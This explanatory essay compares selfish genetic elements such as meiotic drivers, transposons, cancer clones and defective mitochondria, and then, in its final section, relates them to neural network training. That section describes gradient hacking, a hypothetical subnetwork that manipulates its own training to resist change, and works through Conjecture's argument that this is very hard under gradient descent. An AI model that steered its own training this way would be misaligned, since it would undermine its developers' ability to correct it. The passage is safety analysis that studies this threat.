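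In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes the parts of an organism as sharing its reproductive fate, and treats transmissible cancers as rare cases in which a lineage that began inside a body escapes from it. Competition also occurs within the germline, for example among stem cells in the testis.

Plants do not set aside a germline early in development. Their flowers grow from the same stem cells that produce leaves, so a mutation in a branch can reach the seeds, but rigid walls hold plant cells in place, which limits how far a tumour can spread.

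It is less clear why the early separation of germ cells from body cells evolved. The biologist Leo Buss argued in 1987 that it limits conflict between cell lineages. But germ cells that divide less often collect fewer mutations, and selection could favour early separation for that reason even if cells never competed.

### Changing partners

Fair meiosis prevents one variant of a gene from being passed on more often than the carrier's other variant. Recombination, the reshuffling of variants between chromosomes, makes it unpredictable which other variants a gene will be inherited with. Two variants on different chromosomes enter the same egg or sperm half the time, so their chance of staying together for ten generations is about one in a thousand. If they are close together on one chromosome and recombination separates them in 1% of meioses, that chance is about 90%.

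This is why drivers with several components depend on inversions or on those components being close together. *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* points out that sex chromosomes don't have this limit. Where the X and Y do not recombine, any gene on the X can act against any sequence on the Y with no risk of ending up on the same chromosome as its target. This may help explain why so many known drivers are on sex chromosomes, although a skewed sex ratio also makes a driver easy to notice.

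Haig and Grafen (1991), in *Genetic scrambling as a defence against meiotic drive*, proposed that drive favours recombination. A gene elsewhere in the genome that increases crossing over, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, breaks up drivers by separating killers from protected targets. This reduces the harm drivers do to the descendants of the gene's carriers, so the gene spreads. Because new drivers keep arising, Haig and Grafen offered this as a new explanation of what recombination is for. Biologists have several others, including that recombination helps selection to remove harmful mutations.

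More crossing over doesn't weaken every driver, and Ab10 in maize depends on crossing over. *Games in Tetrads* (Haig, 2010) describes genes near centromeres that could exploit the pattern of crossing over by acting against the spores from which they separated in the first division. *Scrambling eggs* (Brandvain and Coop, 2011) studies genes that change the rate of crossing over in females. Such a gene can spread by suppressing a harmful driver if it sits on another chromosome or far away on the same one, or by strengthening the drive if it sits close to the driver.

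### The rest of the genome against one gene

In 1971 the American biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) summarises his argument. A selfish genetic element reduces the success of most of the other genes in the organism, so selection on those genes favours variants that suppress it. Because the other genes far outnumber the selfish element, they are likely to suppress it. Each suppressor spreads because of its own effect on its carriers, so the parliament is only a metaphor.

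Leigh supported the argument with a model of a gene that distorts the sex ratio. The driving Y chromosome from the earlier example shows why a gene that suppresses the driver can gain so much. In the eleventh generation, that population has about 620 males and 204 females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the average daughter leaves three times as many children as the average son. A male with the driving Y normally has only sons. If he also carries a gene on another chromosome that disables the driver, half of his children are daughters and he has about twice as many grandchildren, which benefits all his genes outside the Y.

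Later mathematical work generalized the argument. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, studied drivers that are lethal to organisms carrying two copies. In his model, rare suppressors always became more common, whereas genes that strengthened the drive did so only if they were close enough to the driver on the chromosome. *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact* gives a similar result for any unlinked gene that brings transmission closer to the fair rate of one half.

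The fly *Drosophila simulans* has such a suppressor. The gene *Dox* on its X chromosome disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80% of an affected male's offspring are daughters. According to Presgraves and colleagues, biologists rarely see this effect because *Nmy*, a gene on another chromosome, prevents it. *Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*. Its RNA folds back on itself, and the cell cuts it into pieces about 21 letters long that match the RNA of *Dox* and silence it.

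How much each gene stands to gain matters, as well as how many genes are on each side. In a male mouse with one *t* haplotype, about 5% of the offspring inherit the normal chromosome 17, but 50% would inherit a version that resisted the poison. An unlinked gene already reaches half of the offspring, so it gains only because fewer of its descendants suffer the harm that *t* does. Resistance may therefore come from the chromosome that the driver attacks, as in *Drosophila melanogaster*, where chromosomes with few Responder repeats survive Segregation Distorter.

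### When a suppressor spreads

Suppression takes energy, and the silencing machinery can silence the wrong gene. Scott and West asked when suppression is worthwhile despite these drawbacks. In their model, a large population mates at random, and a gene called the distorter shifts some trait of the organism away from its best value. The distorter reaches a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its carrier's offspring instead of half, and the carrier loses a fraction *c* of its offspring. The distorter spreads when *t*(1 − *c*) > *c*, the same condition as for a meiotic driver.

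An unlinked suppressor then appears. It disables the distorter completely, acts only when the distorter is present, and costs a fraction *q* of the organism's offspring. Once every organism has the distorter, carriers of the suppressor leave (1 − *q*)/(1 − *c*) times as many offspring as the rest, so the suppressor spreads if

*q* < *c*.

In one simulation, a distorter of strength *d* has a transmission gain of *d* and lowers its carrier's fitness by *d*/2, while suppression lowers fitness by 10%. A distorter of strength 0.1 lowers fitness by only 5%, so it escapes suppression. At a strength of 0.5 the loss is 25%, and carriers of a suppressor start with a 20% advantage. As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter disappears, because it loses its transmission gain while suppression still lowers its carriers' fitness. If the suppressor is active even when the distorter is absent, the distorter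 can survive in a harmless state. Crosses with another species can then reveal it.

Selection on the distorter makes its suppression more likely. A mutant that distorts the trait more can replace a weaker one as long as the gain in transmission exceeds the added loss of offspring. With the figures above, this continues up to a strength of 1, where a carrier loses half its offspring and passes the distorter to all the rest. But a suppressor can spread once the strength passes 0.2, because carriers then lose more than 10% of their offspring.

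A population still suffers while it waits for the right mutation. Scott and West therefore also modelled a genome in which distorters and suppressors keep arising. Let *θ* be the share of genes that would gain from a given distortion. If new distorters and new suppressors are equally likely to arise at any suitable gene, the average distortion over time is roughly

*d* × *θ*/(1 − *θ*).

The size of the genome and the mutation rate cancel out, because both speed up the two sides equally. For the genes on the Y chromosome of *Drosophila melanogaster*, *θ* is about 0.001, so the average distortion is a thousandth of the full distortion. For human genes that would gain from an excess of daughters, *θ* is about 0.04, so the average is 4%. Suppression would have no effect on the average only if *θ* were one half.

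The evidence from sex-ratio distorters mostly fits the model. In most species with a driving X, biologists have found suppressors on the Y and on the other chromosomes. Populations of *Drosophila simulans* with stronger distortion also have stronger suppression, and two *Drosophila* species evolved suppression during experiments. In another case, a suppressor spread to every member of a population in about five generations. But the driving X of *D. pseudoobscura* has no known suppressor, and according to *Ancient gene drives*, some drivers may have persisted for hundreds of thousands of years. For the model to fit these cases, suppression would have to lower the organism's fitness, or the necessary mutation would have to be very rare.

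The model also leaves out transposons and most meiotic drivers. Segregation Distorter, a meiotic driver in fruit flies, gains by killing rival sperm, but any harm it does to the fly also lowers its own success. The driver would gain too if that harm were smaller, so there is no conflict over the fly's traits. The model explains why animals seldom behave in ways that benefit only a few of their genes, but it doesn't show that genomes will be free of selfish DNA.

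### Why elephants don't all die of cancer

If selection among organisms favors suppressing parts that defect, suppression should be strongest in species whose parts would otherwise do the most damage. Cancer is a way to test this, because large, long-lived animals have more cells that can mutate and more time for mutations to occur.

In 1977 the statistician Richard Peto compared people with mice. A person has about 1,000 times as many cells and lives at least 30 times as long. If cells of both species mutate at the same yearly rate and cancer takes six mutations, Armitage and Doll's argument implies that a human cell has 30⁶, or about 729 million, times the lifetime cancer risk of a mouse cell. With 1,000 times as many cells, a person would have about 729 billion times the risk of a mouse. Yet people don't get vastly more cancer than mice. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited,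 revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, notes that the expected pattern does hold among people, with tall people getting more cancer than short people and the old getting more than the young.

Cells seem to mutate more slowly in long-lived species. Alex Cagan and colleagues sequenced intestinal cells from 16 mammal species in 2022. Human cells gained about 47 single-letter mutations a year and mouse cells about 800, but the total per cell at the end of life differed only about threefold across the species. If two species end life with the same number of mutations per cell, Peto's factor of 729 million no longer applies, leaving only the 1,000-fold difference in the number of cells.

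Elephants have an additional defence. Humans have one *TP53* gene in each set of chromosomes, whereas elephants have 20. All but one are retrogenes, DNA copies of the gene's RNA that were inserted into a chromosome. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen, Joshua Schiffman and colleagues exposed blood cells to radiation, and about twice as many elephant cells as human cells responded by dying. They also estimated from zoo records that about 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people.

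The extra copies probably help, but they may not have evolved because elephants grew large. In 2021 Juan Manuel Vazquez and Lynch found that elephants' small relatives also have many duplicated tumour suppressor genes. Some of the protection may therefore have evolved before the large body and made it possible.

Comparisons across many species conflict on whether cancer risk rises with body size. In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues used records of 110,148 adult zoo mammals from 191 species. After allowing for age, they found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of body mass and life expectancy. In *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), Zachary Compton and colleagues used 16,049 examinations of dead animals from 292 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. They counted all tumours, including those that had not killed the animal, and found that tumours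 were more common in larger species. For malignant tumours alone, the trend appeared only after they allowed for the length of pregnancy or incubation.

Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) rejected the paradox in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*. They analysed 263 species from the same animal groups, using methods that allow for shared ancestry, and found more cancer in larger species. In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that Peto had asked why risk does not rise in proportion to the number of cells, and had never predicted a complete absence of correlation.

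The reply seems right, because cancer rates increase so little with body size. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (2025) calculates from Butler and colleagues' data that cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If each cell carried the same risk in every species, and 2.5% of the smallest animals got cancer, practically all of the largest would get it. Size is also a poor predictor of cancer rates in individual species. Compton and colleagues found tumours in 63% of ferrets but in fewer than 0.4% of black-footed penguins.

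The history of body size gives better evidence that selection is responsible. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals evolved tighter control of cell growth as their size changed. Such comparisons cannot rule out other causes. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* uses the dispute to examine how much statistical choices affect the answer. Most of the records also come from animals in human care, which often live longer than they would in the wild, where their defences evolved.

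### How long suppression takes to evolve

A suppressor spreads only if organisms that carry it leave more offspring than organisms that do not. A new variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of surviving its first generations, because most new variants are lost by chance. It therefore has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it becomes established. If the mutation occurs in one birth in ten million, that takes about 500 million births. The variant then takes about 900 generations to rise from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. With a 20% advantage, the same rise takes about 50 generations.

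The harm must also reduce the number of offspring for selection to act against it. A cancer that kills an animal after it has stopped breeding and raising young barely reduces that number, so selection does little to prevent it.

A driving Y chromosome can also wipe out a population before a new suppressor arises, as happened in several of Lyttle's fly cages. *Experimental population genetics of meiotic drive systems* reports that other cage populations evolved to suppress the driver, although they had started without any of the known suppressors of large effect.

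## Which preconditions the biological cases share

Transposons, meiotic drivers and cancers work through different molecules, but they spread under much the same conditions. Together, five conditions are enough for a part to gain while the whole loses:

1. Heritable variation: the parts inside one whole differ, and copies of a part inherit its differences.
2. Independent copying: a part can leave copies at a rate that the reproduction of the whole does not fix.
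3. Local advantage: the behaviour that harms the whole also makes the part do better than rival parts in the same whole.
4. Repeated rounds: the parts compete many times, either within the life of one whole or across sexual generations.
5. Weak or late selection among wholes: the wholes with defecting parts don't lose enough offspring, or don't lose them soon enough, to cancel the part's gain.

A part can do great damage under these five conditions, but complex adaptations usually take far longer to evolve than one organism lives. To evolve them, the part also needs a way to leave the whole before the whole dies. It can leave through sex, infection, or horizontal transfer (the passing of DNA between organisms that are not parent and offspring).

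The five conditions correspond to terms in Price's equation. The term for selection within wholes is zero if all the parts in a whole are alike, or if they all leave the same number of copies. For a trait that harms the whole, this term is positive only if the trait gives parts an advantage over others in the same whole. The term for selection among wholes is negative for such a trait, so the trait spreads as long as the positive term is larger in magnitude. The equation covers a single round, so a small difference between the terms needs many rounds to have much effect.

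| Condition | Transposons | Meiotic drivers | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable variation | Copies mutate, and later copies inherit the mutations | A parent carries two variants of the same gene | Cells mutate, and daughter cells inherit the mutations |
| Independent copying | Extra copies between cell divisions | More than half of the eggs, sperm or offspring | Cells divide, or stay in the tissue, when healthy cells would not |
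| Local advantage from harm | Insertions that damage the host add copies | Killing rival sperm or spores, or taking the place in the egg | Clear in tumours, doubtful for most clones in normal tissue |
| Repeated rounds | Sexual generations | Sexual generations | Cell divisions over years or decades |
| Weak or late selection among wholes | Each copy does little harm, or nearly all offspring inherit the element | Carriers lose less than the driver gains | Most cancers kill after the breeding years |
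| A way out | Eggs and sperm, and occasionally another species | Eggs and sperm | Almost none, apart from a few transmissible cancers |

One missing condition can stop the process. A mutation favoured in the testis has no advantage in a man who inherited it, because his stem cells all carry it and so do not differ. A mature nerve cell can acquire a mutation in a RAS gene, but it no longer divides, which is one reason most brain tumours in adults grow from other kinds of cell. A skin cell that has left the bottom layer falls off within weeks, usually before a mutation in it can have any effect.

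### Extra copies and unfair shares

McLaughlin and Malik distinguish two forms of independent copying. Transposons, like infectious viruses, have an over-replication advantage, because they make more copies of themselves than the host makes of its genome. Meiotic drivers have a transmission advantage.

A driver's advantage ends once it has replaced every rival variant in the population, although it may continue to harm the organism. A transposon that has reached every member of a population can still increase from one copy per genome to ten or a hundred. McLaughlin and Malik note that transposon activity produced half or more of the human genome and over 80% of the maize genome.

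A transposon also has to keep copying itself to last. The host usually doesn't need it, so selection among hosts does not remove mutations that break it. A full-length human LINE has about 6,000 DNA letters. If each letter mutates about 1.2 times per 100 million generations, a copy acquires a new mutation roughly every 14,000 generations. Many of these mutations are harmless to the transposon, but over millions of generations almost every copy would stop working. The family survives only if intact copies make new ones faster than mutation disables them.

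Cancer can involve both kinds of advantage. A growing tumour adds cells to the body, much as a transposon adds DNA to the genome. A clone in the lining of the oesophagus has to displace its neighbours, so it is more like a driver. This may be why mutant clones can cover much of a healthy oesophagus without forming a lump.

The distinction also affects which genes evolve resistance. Resistance to a driver may come from the chromosome it attacks, as with Segregation Distorter, but a transposon doesn't harm one particular chromosome, so any of the host's genes can gain by suppressing it. Humans have more than 400 KRAB zinc finger genes, whose proteins bind particular DNA sequences and recruit the machinery that silences them. Many of these proteins target just one transposon family each, and McLaughlin and Malik attribute the large number of these genes to a long history of adaptation and counter-adaptation.

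### Defective mitochondria in small and large populations

Comparing the three cases can suggest which conditions matter, but an experiment that changes one condition is better evidence. Mitochondria are convenient for such experiments because they have their own small genome, and a cell contains many copies of it. Unlike a chromosome, a mitochondrial genome can be copied more than once per cell division, so some versions can multiply faster than others.

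Baker's yeast is especially useful because it can live by fermenting sugar, without respiration. Cells that cannot respire form small colonies, so geneticists call them petites. According to *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?*, petites arise at a frequency of about 1% but seem to be rare in nature, because they grow more slowly than normal cells when oxygen is available.

Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, modeled competition between normal and defective mitochondrial genomes. In their model, defective genomes replicate faster than normal ones inside a cell and accumulate when selection among cells for efficient respiration is weak. They built yeast strains whose cells contained both types of genome and grew them in populations of different effective size. Chance affects a population more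 strongly when its effective size is small, as it is when only a few cells found each new culture. As the model predicted, the inability to respire evolved only in the small populations.

A small population weakens selection among cells but has little effect on selection among the mitochondrial genomes inside each cell. When only a few cells start the next culture, luck largely determines which ones they are, so a cell that grows slightly faster than the others has little advantage. The number of mitochondrial genomes in each cell stays about the same, so the faster-replicating version continues to gain there. As a rule of thumb, selection among *N* individuals is ineffective when the differences in their success are smaller than about 1/*N*. A defect that reduces its carrier's offspring by 5% would therefore largely escape selection in a population of ten but not in a population of a thousand.

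Chance could also carry a defective genome to a high frequency in a small population, even if it had no advantage inside the cell. As a control, Taylor and colleagues used mitochondrial mutations that make yeast resistant to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These mutations did not tend to become more or less common in any culture. The defective genomes therefore seem to have increased because they had an advantage inside cells, and not because small populations favour every mitochondrial mutation.

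In *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) varied the same condition in an animal, the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis briggsae*. Many wild strains carry a mitochondrial genome that lacks about 870 to 890 DNA letters, including part of a gene needed for respiration. The shortened genome has a transmission advantage of about 1% per generation over the intact one. Some strains with high levels of the shortened genome have fewer offspring and feed more slowly, although another has a normal number of offspring.

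The experiment ran populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worms for up to 50 generations, with five replicates of each size for each of six wild strains. In the smallest populations, a single worm founded each generation, and a relative replaced it only if it laid no eggs. A worm that laid half as many eggs as normal could therefore found the next generation just as well as a healthy one, so there was almost no selection among worms.

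The deletion tended to reach higher levels in the smaller populations, and in some populations of 1,000 it declined. Nine new kinds of deletion also appeared, eight of them only in populations of one or ten worms and the ninth in a population of 100. The researchers tested pools of worms and could have missed a new deletion carried by only a few worms out of a thousand, which could account for part of this difference. It would not explain why the existing deletion declined in some of the largest populations.

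The worms also show how much the supply of variation matters. The usual deletion arises between two identical 21-letter DNA sequences. Strains in which one of these sequences differs by two letters have much less of the deletion.

With an advantage of 1%, the shortened genome would rise from half of a worm's mitochondrial DNA to only about 62% after 50 generations, if nothing opposed it. *Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes another deletion that rose to 90% within cells while significantly reducing the worms' fitness. This happened in a mutation accumulation experiment, in which researchers keep populations as small as possible so that selection removes few harmful mutations.

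These studies mostly infer the advantage inside the animal from changes over generations, but researchers can also measure it directly. *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection* follows a deletion in *C. elegans* as the worms develop. The share of mitochondrial DNA that carries the deletion rises steadily during a worm's life, before selection among worms' offspring can affect it.

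### Sex, infection and new hosts

In the yeast and nematode experiments, the defective genomes could harm their hosts without leaving the lineage of cells or worms in which they arose. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so a mitochondrial genome cannot move from one maternal line into another. If the genome weakens a line of mothers and daughters, it declines with them, however well it spreads inside each worm.

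Yeast is different because a new cell can inherit mitochondria from both parents. Some petites, called hypersuppressive, pass their defective mitochondrial genome to up to 100% of offspring when they mate with normal cells. By Hickey's argument about transposons, such a genome can spread even if it reduces its carriers' offspring by almost half.

Jasmin and Zeyl (2013), in *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations*, tested whether mating with unrelated cells favours cheaters, which they define as defective genomes that outcompete normal ones for transmission. Cheaters were rare among a large sample of spontaneous petites. Most of the mutations harmed the cell without giving the mutant genome an advantage within it. But when the researchers forced the yeast to outcross, cheaters evolved even in populations repeatedly reduced to a small size.

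The role of small population size differed between the two yeast experiments because they had different starting points. Taylor and colleagues found that a small population helped defective genomes, which their strains already contained. Jasmin and Zeyl treated small size as an obstacle that the cheaters overcame, since those cheaters had to come from new mutations, which are scarce in a small population.

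Each mating can carry a transposon into a genome that lacks it, and horizontal transfer occasionally carries one into a new species. Once a host species has silenced a transposon, the remaining copies gradually decay. An active copy that reaches a new species can spread again in a population that has no specific defence against it, as the P element did in *D. melanogaster* and then in *D. simulans*. Transposons could therefore persist for much longer than they stay active in any one host species.

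The ability to spread to new hosts makes lasting adaptation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The canine transmissible tumour has passed between dogs for thousands of years, yet researchers found little evidence that its cells are still adapting.

### Is a tumour a Darwinian population?

Some philosophers doubt that selection among cells explains much about cancer. They accept that tumour cells meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions are easy to meet. Godfrey-Smith proposed a graded standard in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). His scale runs from minimal cases, in which individuals vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, to paradigm cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations. The table lists five of his criteria for placing a population on this scale, and a tumour scores higher on some than on others.

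| Criterion | What it measures | Tumour cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | How closely offspring resemble their parents | High for single letters of DNA, lower where cells gain or lose whole chromosomes |
| Abundance of variation | How much individuals differ | High in most tumours |
| Competition | How much one individual's reproduction reduces another's | Strong where space is limited, weaker while a tumour has room to grow |
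| Continuity | Whether similar individuals have similar success | Mixed, since a change of one letter can have a large effect |
| Intrinsic causes | Whether success depends on an individual's own features | Partial, since it also depends on blood supply and surrounding tissue |

In 2012 the philosopher Pierre-Luc Germain used this framework to argue that cancer cells meet the minimal requirements but are not a paradigm case. He concluded that their best-known adaptations do not result from a long accumulation of evolutionary changes and are better explained by how healthy cells already work. A tumour cell that moves through tissue or attracts blood vessels is using abilities that cells also use when an embryo develops or a wound heals.

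Arithmetic supports part of this argument, because a mutation that arises late in a freely growing tumour has little time to take over. If no cells die, a single cell needs only 30 doublings to produce a billion cells. Suppose a mutation arises when a tumour has a million cells, and the mutant cells divide 10% more often than the rest. After ten more doublings of the other cells, the tumour has about a billion cells, of which about 2,000 are mutants, or two in a million. Even if the mutants divided twice as often as the rest, they would make up only about 0.1% of the tumour.

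Real tumours lose many cells, so they go through more rounds of division than their final cell count would require. Treatment can also change which cells dominate, as when imatinib kills most of a patient's leukaemia cells and a rare resistant cell multiplies to replace them.

In their 2016 reply to Germain, Christopher Lean and Anya Plutynski agree that cancer is partly a by-product of selection among organisms, because its cells take over signalling pathways that evolved for the body's benefit. Cancer also depends on features of animal bodies such as the ability of cells to change type. But Lean and Plutynski hold that selection acts on cancer at several levels, including among cells, and that an explanation of cancer must include all of them.

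Their view seems to explain better how a tumour develops, because it accounts for the surplus of protein-changing mutations. But Germain is right that each tumour accumulates little adaptation. Its driver mutations and larger chromosomal changes together are very few compared with the changes that produced a working LINE. Even so, a minimal Darwinian population is enough for harm to occur.

### Selection by persistence alone

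Both sides of this debate consider cells, which reproduce. A whole tumour is a particular arrangement of cancer cells, blood vessels and supporting tissue, and it usually leaves no offspring tumours with the same arrangement. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) ask in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* whether ideas about selection can still help to describe such things.

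Thomas and colleagues build on a 2023 proposal by Wong and colleagues called selection for function. It applies to systems, living or not, whose components interact and keep forming different arrangements. Some arrangements last longer than others and therefore become more common. Thomas and colleagues' examples include tumours, microbial communities and the chemical networks that preceded life.

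Beach sand is a simple case without reproduction. Much of it is quartz, largely because weather breaks down many other minerals faster. Suppose a deposit starts with equal numbers of two kinds of grain, and the first kind loses half its remaining grains every 10,000 years and the second every 20,000. After 100,000 years, only 1.6% of the original grains are left, and 97% of those are the longer-lasting kind.

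Persistence alone can change the proportions of parts, but it cannot increase their numbers or improve them. A quartz grain that outlasts softer grains does not become harder. Improvement without inheritance is possible if new arrangements keep forming and the lasting ones remain, but it soon becomes slow. If each new arrangement is independent of the earlier ones, the chance that the hundredth is the best so far is 1 in 100, and the chance for the thousandth is 1 in 1,000. We would expect about seven records in the first thousand attempts. Selection with inheritance is much more efficient because each new variant starts from one that has already succeeded.

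Thomas and colleagues present selection for function as a way of describing systems, not as a new cause of evolution. It requires many coexisting arrangements that differ in how long they last, so it can't apply to something unique such as the biosphere. They warn against equating persistence with inheritance, and they say that Darwinian selection remains the most efficient route to cumulative adaptation where heredity is strong. They acknowledge that other authors have questioned how general and useful the idea is.

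A part can come to dominate the whole because it is harder to remove than its rivals. *NOTCH1* clones in the oesophagus spread partly because fewer of their cells mature and leave, but those cells also divide, so the clones can expand as well as persist. Parts that persist but cannot copy themselves can still dominate the whole, but they cannot accumulate adaptations for doing so.

### When it is fair to speak of a goal

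Biologists often talk as if genes wanted things. The practice comes from the gene's-eye view of evolution, which treats genes as the lasting units and organisms as their temporary carriers. It can be a quick way to find the right answer. For example, if we ask what a gene on the Y chromosome would "want", we can see that it would gain if fathers had only sons, as happens with Hamilton's driving Y. A full model then has to show whether such a gene can spread.

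Sometimes goal language also describes something about the part itself. The philosopher Samir Okasha discussed when this is so in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). In Prieto's summary, a unit counts as an agent in the relevant sense if many of its adaptive traits work together towards a single overall goal, a requirement Okasha calls unity of purpose. Okasha distinguishes this from treating evolution itself as an agent, as when people say that nature "chooses" a trait.

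A LINE satisfies the requirement quite well, because the signal that makes the cell transcribe it and the two proteins it encodes all help make more LINEs. The *t* haplotype in mice is similar, because its poison genes, its altered SMOK and its inversions all help it reach more offspring. But the lethal mutations it has accumulated do not, and its poison apparently does some harm to its own sperm.

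The idea fits less well with most cancers. A broken *NOTCH1* gene helps a clone spread, but a single broken gene has no set of traits that work together. Different clones in a tumour compete, as in the pancreatic cancer experiments, so the tumour often lacks unity of purpose too.

An organism can lack a single goal for a particular trait. In *Drosophila simulans*, the *Dox* gene on the X chromosome would gain if a father had mostly daughters, while its suppressor, *Nmy*, gains from restoring the normal sex ratio, so there is no single ratio that the male is adapted to produce. For most other traits, nearly all of an animal's genes gain or lose together, so speaking of the animal's goal does no harm.

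Even where goal language is fair, it doesn't imply that anything in the part represents the goal. A thermostat has a setting that stands for a temperature, and it compares the room's temperature with that setting. A transposase is a protein whose shape lets it bind to certain DNA sequences, and it has no record of how many copies exist or should exist. The P element transposase moves both broken and intact P elements, although moving the broken ones slows the spread of the intact ones. In hybrid flies, it keeps moving P elements even when the resulting sterility means that those copies are lost with the fly.

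Some transposons nevertheless move at times that benefit them, as if they could plan. *Escherichia coli* attaches small chemical groups to its DNA, and for a short time after a stretch is copied, only one of its two strands has them. In 1985 Nancy Kleckner's laboratory reported that the bacterial transposon IS10 is much more likely to move during this period. This timing helps the transposon because the cell has just made a second copy of the same stretch. If the transposon leaves a gap in one copy when it moves, the other is still intact and contains the transposon.

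IS10 doesn't need to represent this advantage. Its transposase binds better to DNA in this temporary state, and the cell also transcribes the transposase gene more readily then. IS10 has this apparently goal-directed timing because earlier variants that moved at worse times would have killed more of their hosts or left fewer copies.

Cells are more complicated because they contain states that work like a thermostat's setting. A cell short of oxygen releases signals that attract blood vessels, and it releases fewer when the supply recovers. Cancer cells use the same system. But the state that controls this system tracks oxygen, and it evolved because it helped bodies survive. No part of the cell is known to track how far its clone has spread.

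## What gradient descent does to one part of a network

Discussions of AI safety compare neural networks with the biological cases in two ways. One likens cancer to an agent that arises inside a network during training, meaning a part that computes how to reach a goal of its own. If such a part could also predict how training would change it, it might alter the network's performance to steer those changes to other parts, which researchers call gradient hacking. The other compares meiotic drivers with subnetworks that resist change without needing a goal. These subnetworks will still be there when training ends, whether or not they help the network.

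Both versions require a part that keeps or gains influence even though the network would do better without it. Whether training allows this depends on how each step changes each parameter.

### One training step by hand

Gradient descent changes every parameter *θ* by the same rule:

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*θ*

The slope ∂*L*/∂*θ* is the rate at which the loss *L* would rise if the parameter *θ* alone increased, and *η* is the step size, a small number the programmer chooses. Because of the minus sign, each update moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

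Suppose a network has only four parameters and its output is *ab* + *cd*. It trains on a single example, for which the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

*L* = ½(*ab* + *cd* − 1)²

The parameters start at *a* = 0.6, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.4 and *d* = −0.5, and the step size is 0.1. The subnetwork *ab* contributes 0.6 to the output and *cd* contributes −0.2, so the output is 0.4, the error is −0.6 and the loss is 0.18. Without *cd*, the output would be 0.6 and the loss 0.08, so *cd* is harmful.

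Raising *a* by a small amount raises the output by *b* times that amount, so the slope for *a* is the error times *b*, or −0.6. The same method gives the other three slopes.

| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | −0.6 | +0.06 | 0.66 |
| *b* | 1 | −0.36 | +0.036 | 1.036 |
| *c* | 0.4 | +0.3 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| *d* | −0.5 | −0.24 | +0.024 | −0.476 |

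After the step, *ab* is about 0.684 and *cd* is about −0.176. The helpful part has grown by 14% and the harmful part has shrunk by 12%. The output is now 0.508, and the loss has fallen to 0.121.

### Nothing is copied

A cancer cell or a transposon gains by leaving more copies than its rivals. In the four-parameter network, a gradient descent step copies neither *ab* nor *cd*. Neither has a rival version in the network, the way a gene variant has a rival on the matching chromosome. A part can only gain or lose influence, which here means the size of its contribution to the output.

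How much influence a part gains depends on the whole network's loss. All four slopes contain the factor −0.6, the error in the network's output, and nothing in the rule rewards *cd* for doing better than *ab*. A clone in the oesophagus, by contrast, gains space by crowding out its neighbours. If *cd* weakened *ab*, the output would move further from 1, and the larger error would make the next step shrink *cd* faster.

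Training doesn't always remove a harmful part, though. If the network keeps training on this one example, the output approaches 1 and the changes shrink toward zero, because every slope has the error as a factor. By then *ab* is about 1.11 and *cd* is about −0.11. The helpful part has grown enough to cancel the harmful one, so training no longer changes *cd*.

More varied examples would remove it. Suppose the network also trains on an example that activates only *cd* and has a correct output of 0. Then no value of *ab* can make up for *cd* on both examples, and the loss reaches zero only when *ab* is 1 and *cd* is 0. Training reduces the error, but it eliminates the part that causes the error only if the examples leave no other way to remove the error.

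A lack of copying does not by itself rule out selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes a definition of selection that requires neither copying nor a population. Under this definition, a system's features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and a state must tend to last about as long as the states just before it. One of the paper's examples is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each, on which someone tries one random setting per second until the wheels show a particular phrase. That would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock.

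Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent doesn't fit the condition of random variation well, because it calculates the direction in which each parameter should move. Even on his definition, what lasts depends on the whole network, because a parameter stops changing when its slope is close to zero, meaning a small change to it would barely lower the loss.

This weakens the comparison with meiotic drive. A subnetwork can resist change because it is inactive on every training example, so its gradient is zero. It then does the network no harm on those examples, much like a transposon that the cell has silenced. A subnetwork can also resist change because altering it would raise the loss, but in that case it is helping the network. In both cases the subnetwork only stays as it was, whereas a meiotic driver can spread from one carrier to most of a population.

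### The argument that training leaves no slack

The AI safety company Conjecture generalized from observations like these in *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023). It concluded that under ideal gradient descent, a subnetwork that steers training towards its own goal probably could not form, or could not last long.

The argument begins with the fact that every parameter changes at once, each according to its own slope. Suppose a subnetwork H makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong outputs. The same training step then does five things:

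- It disrupts the calculation inside H.
- It alters the connections that bring H its inputs.
- It weakens the connections from H to X.
- It makes X less sensitive to what H sends.
- It reduces the effect of X on the final output.

H cannot protect one of these places by giving up another, because the rule treats them all separately.

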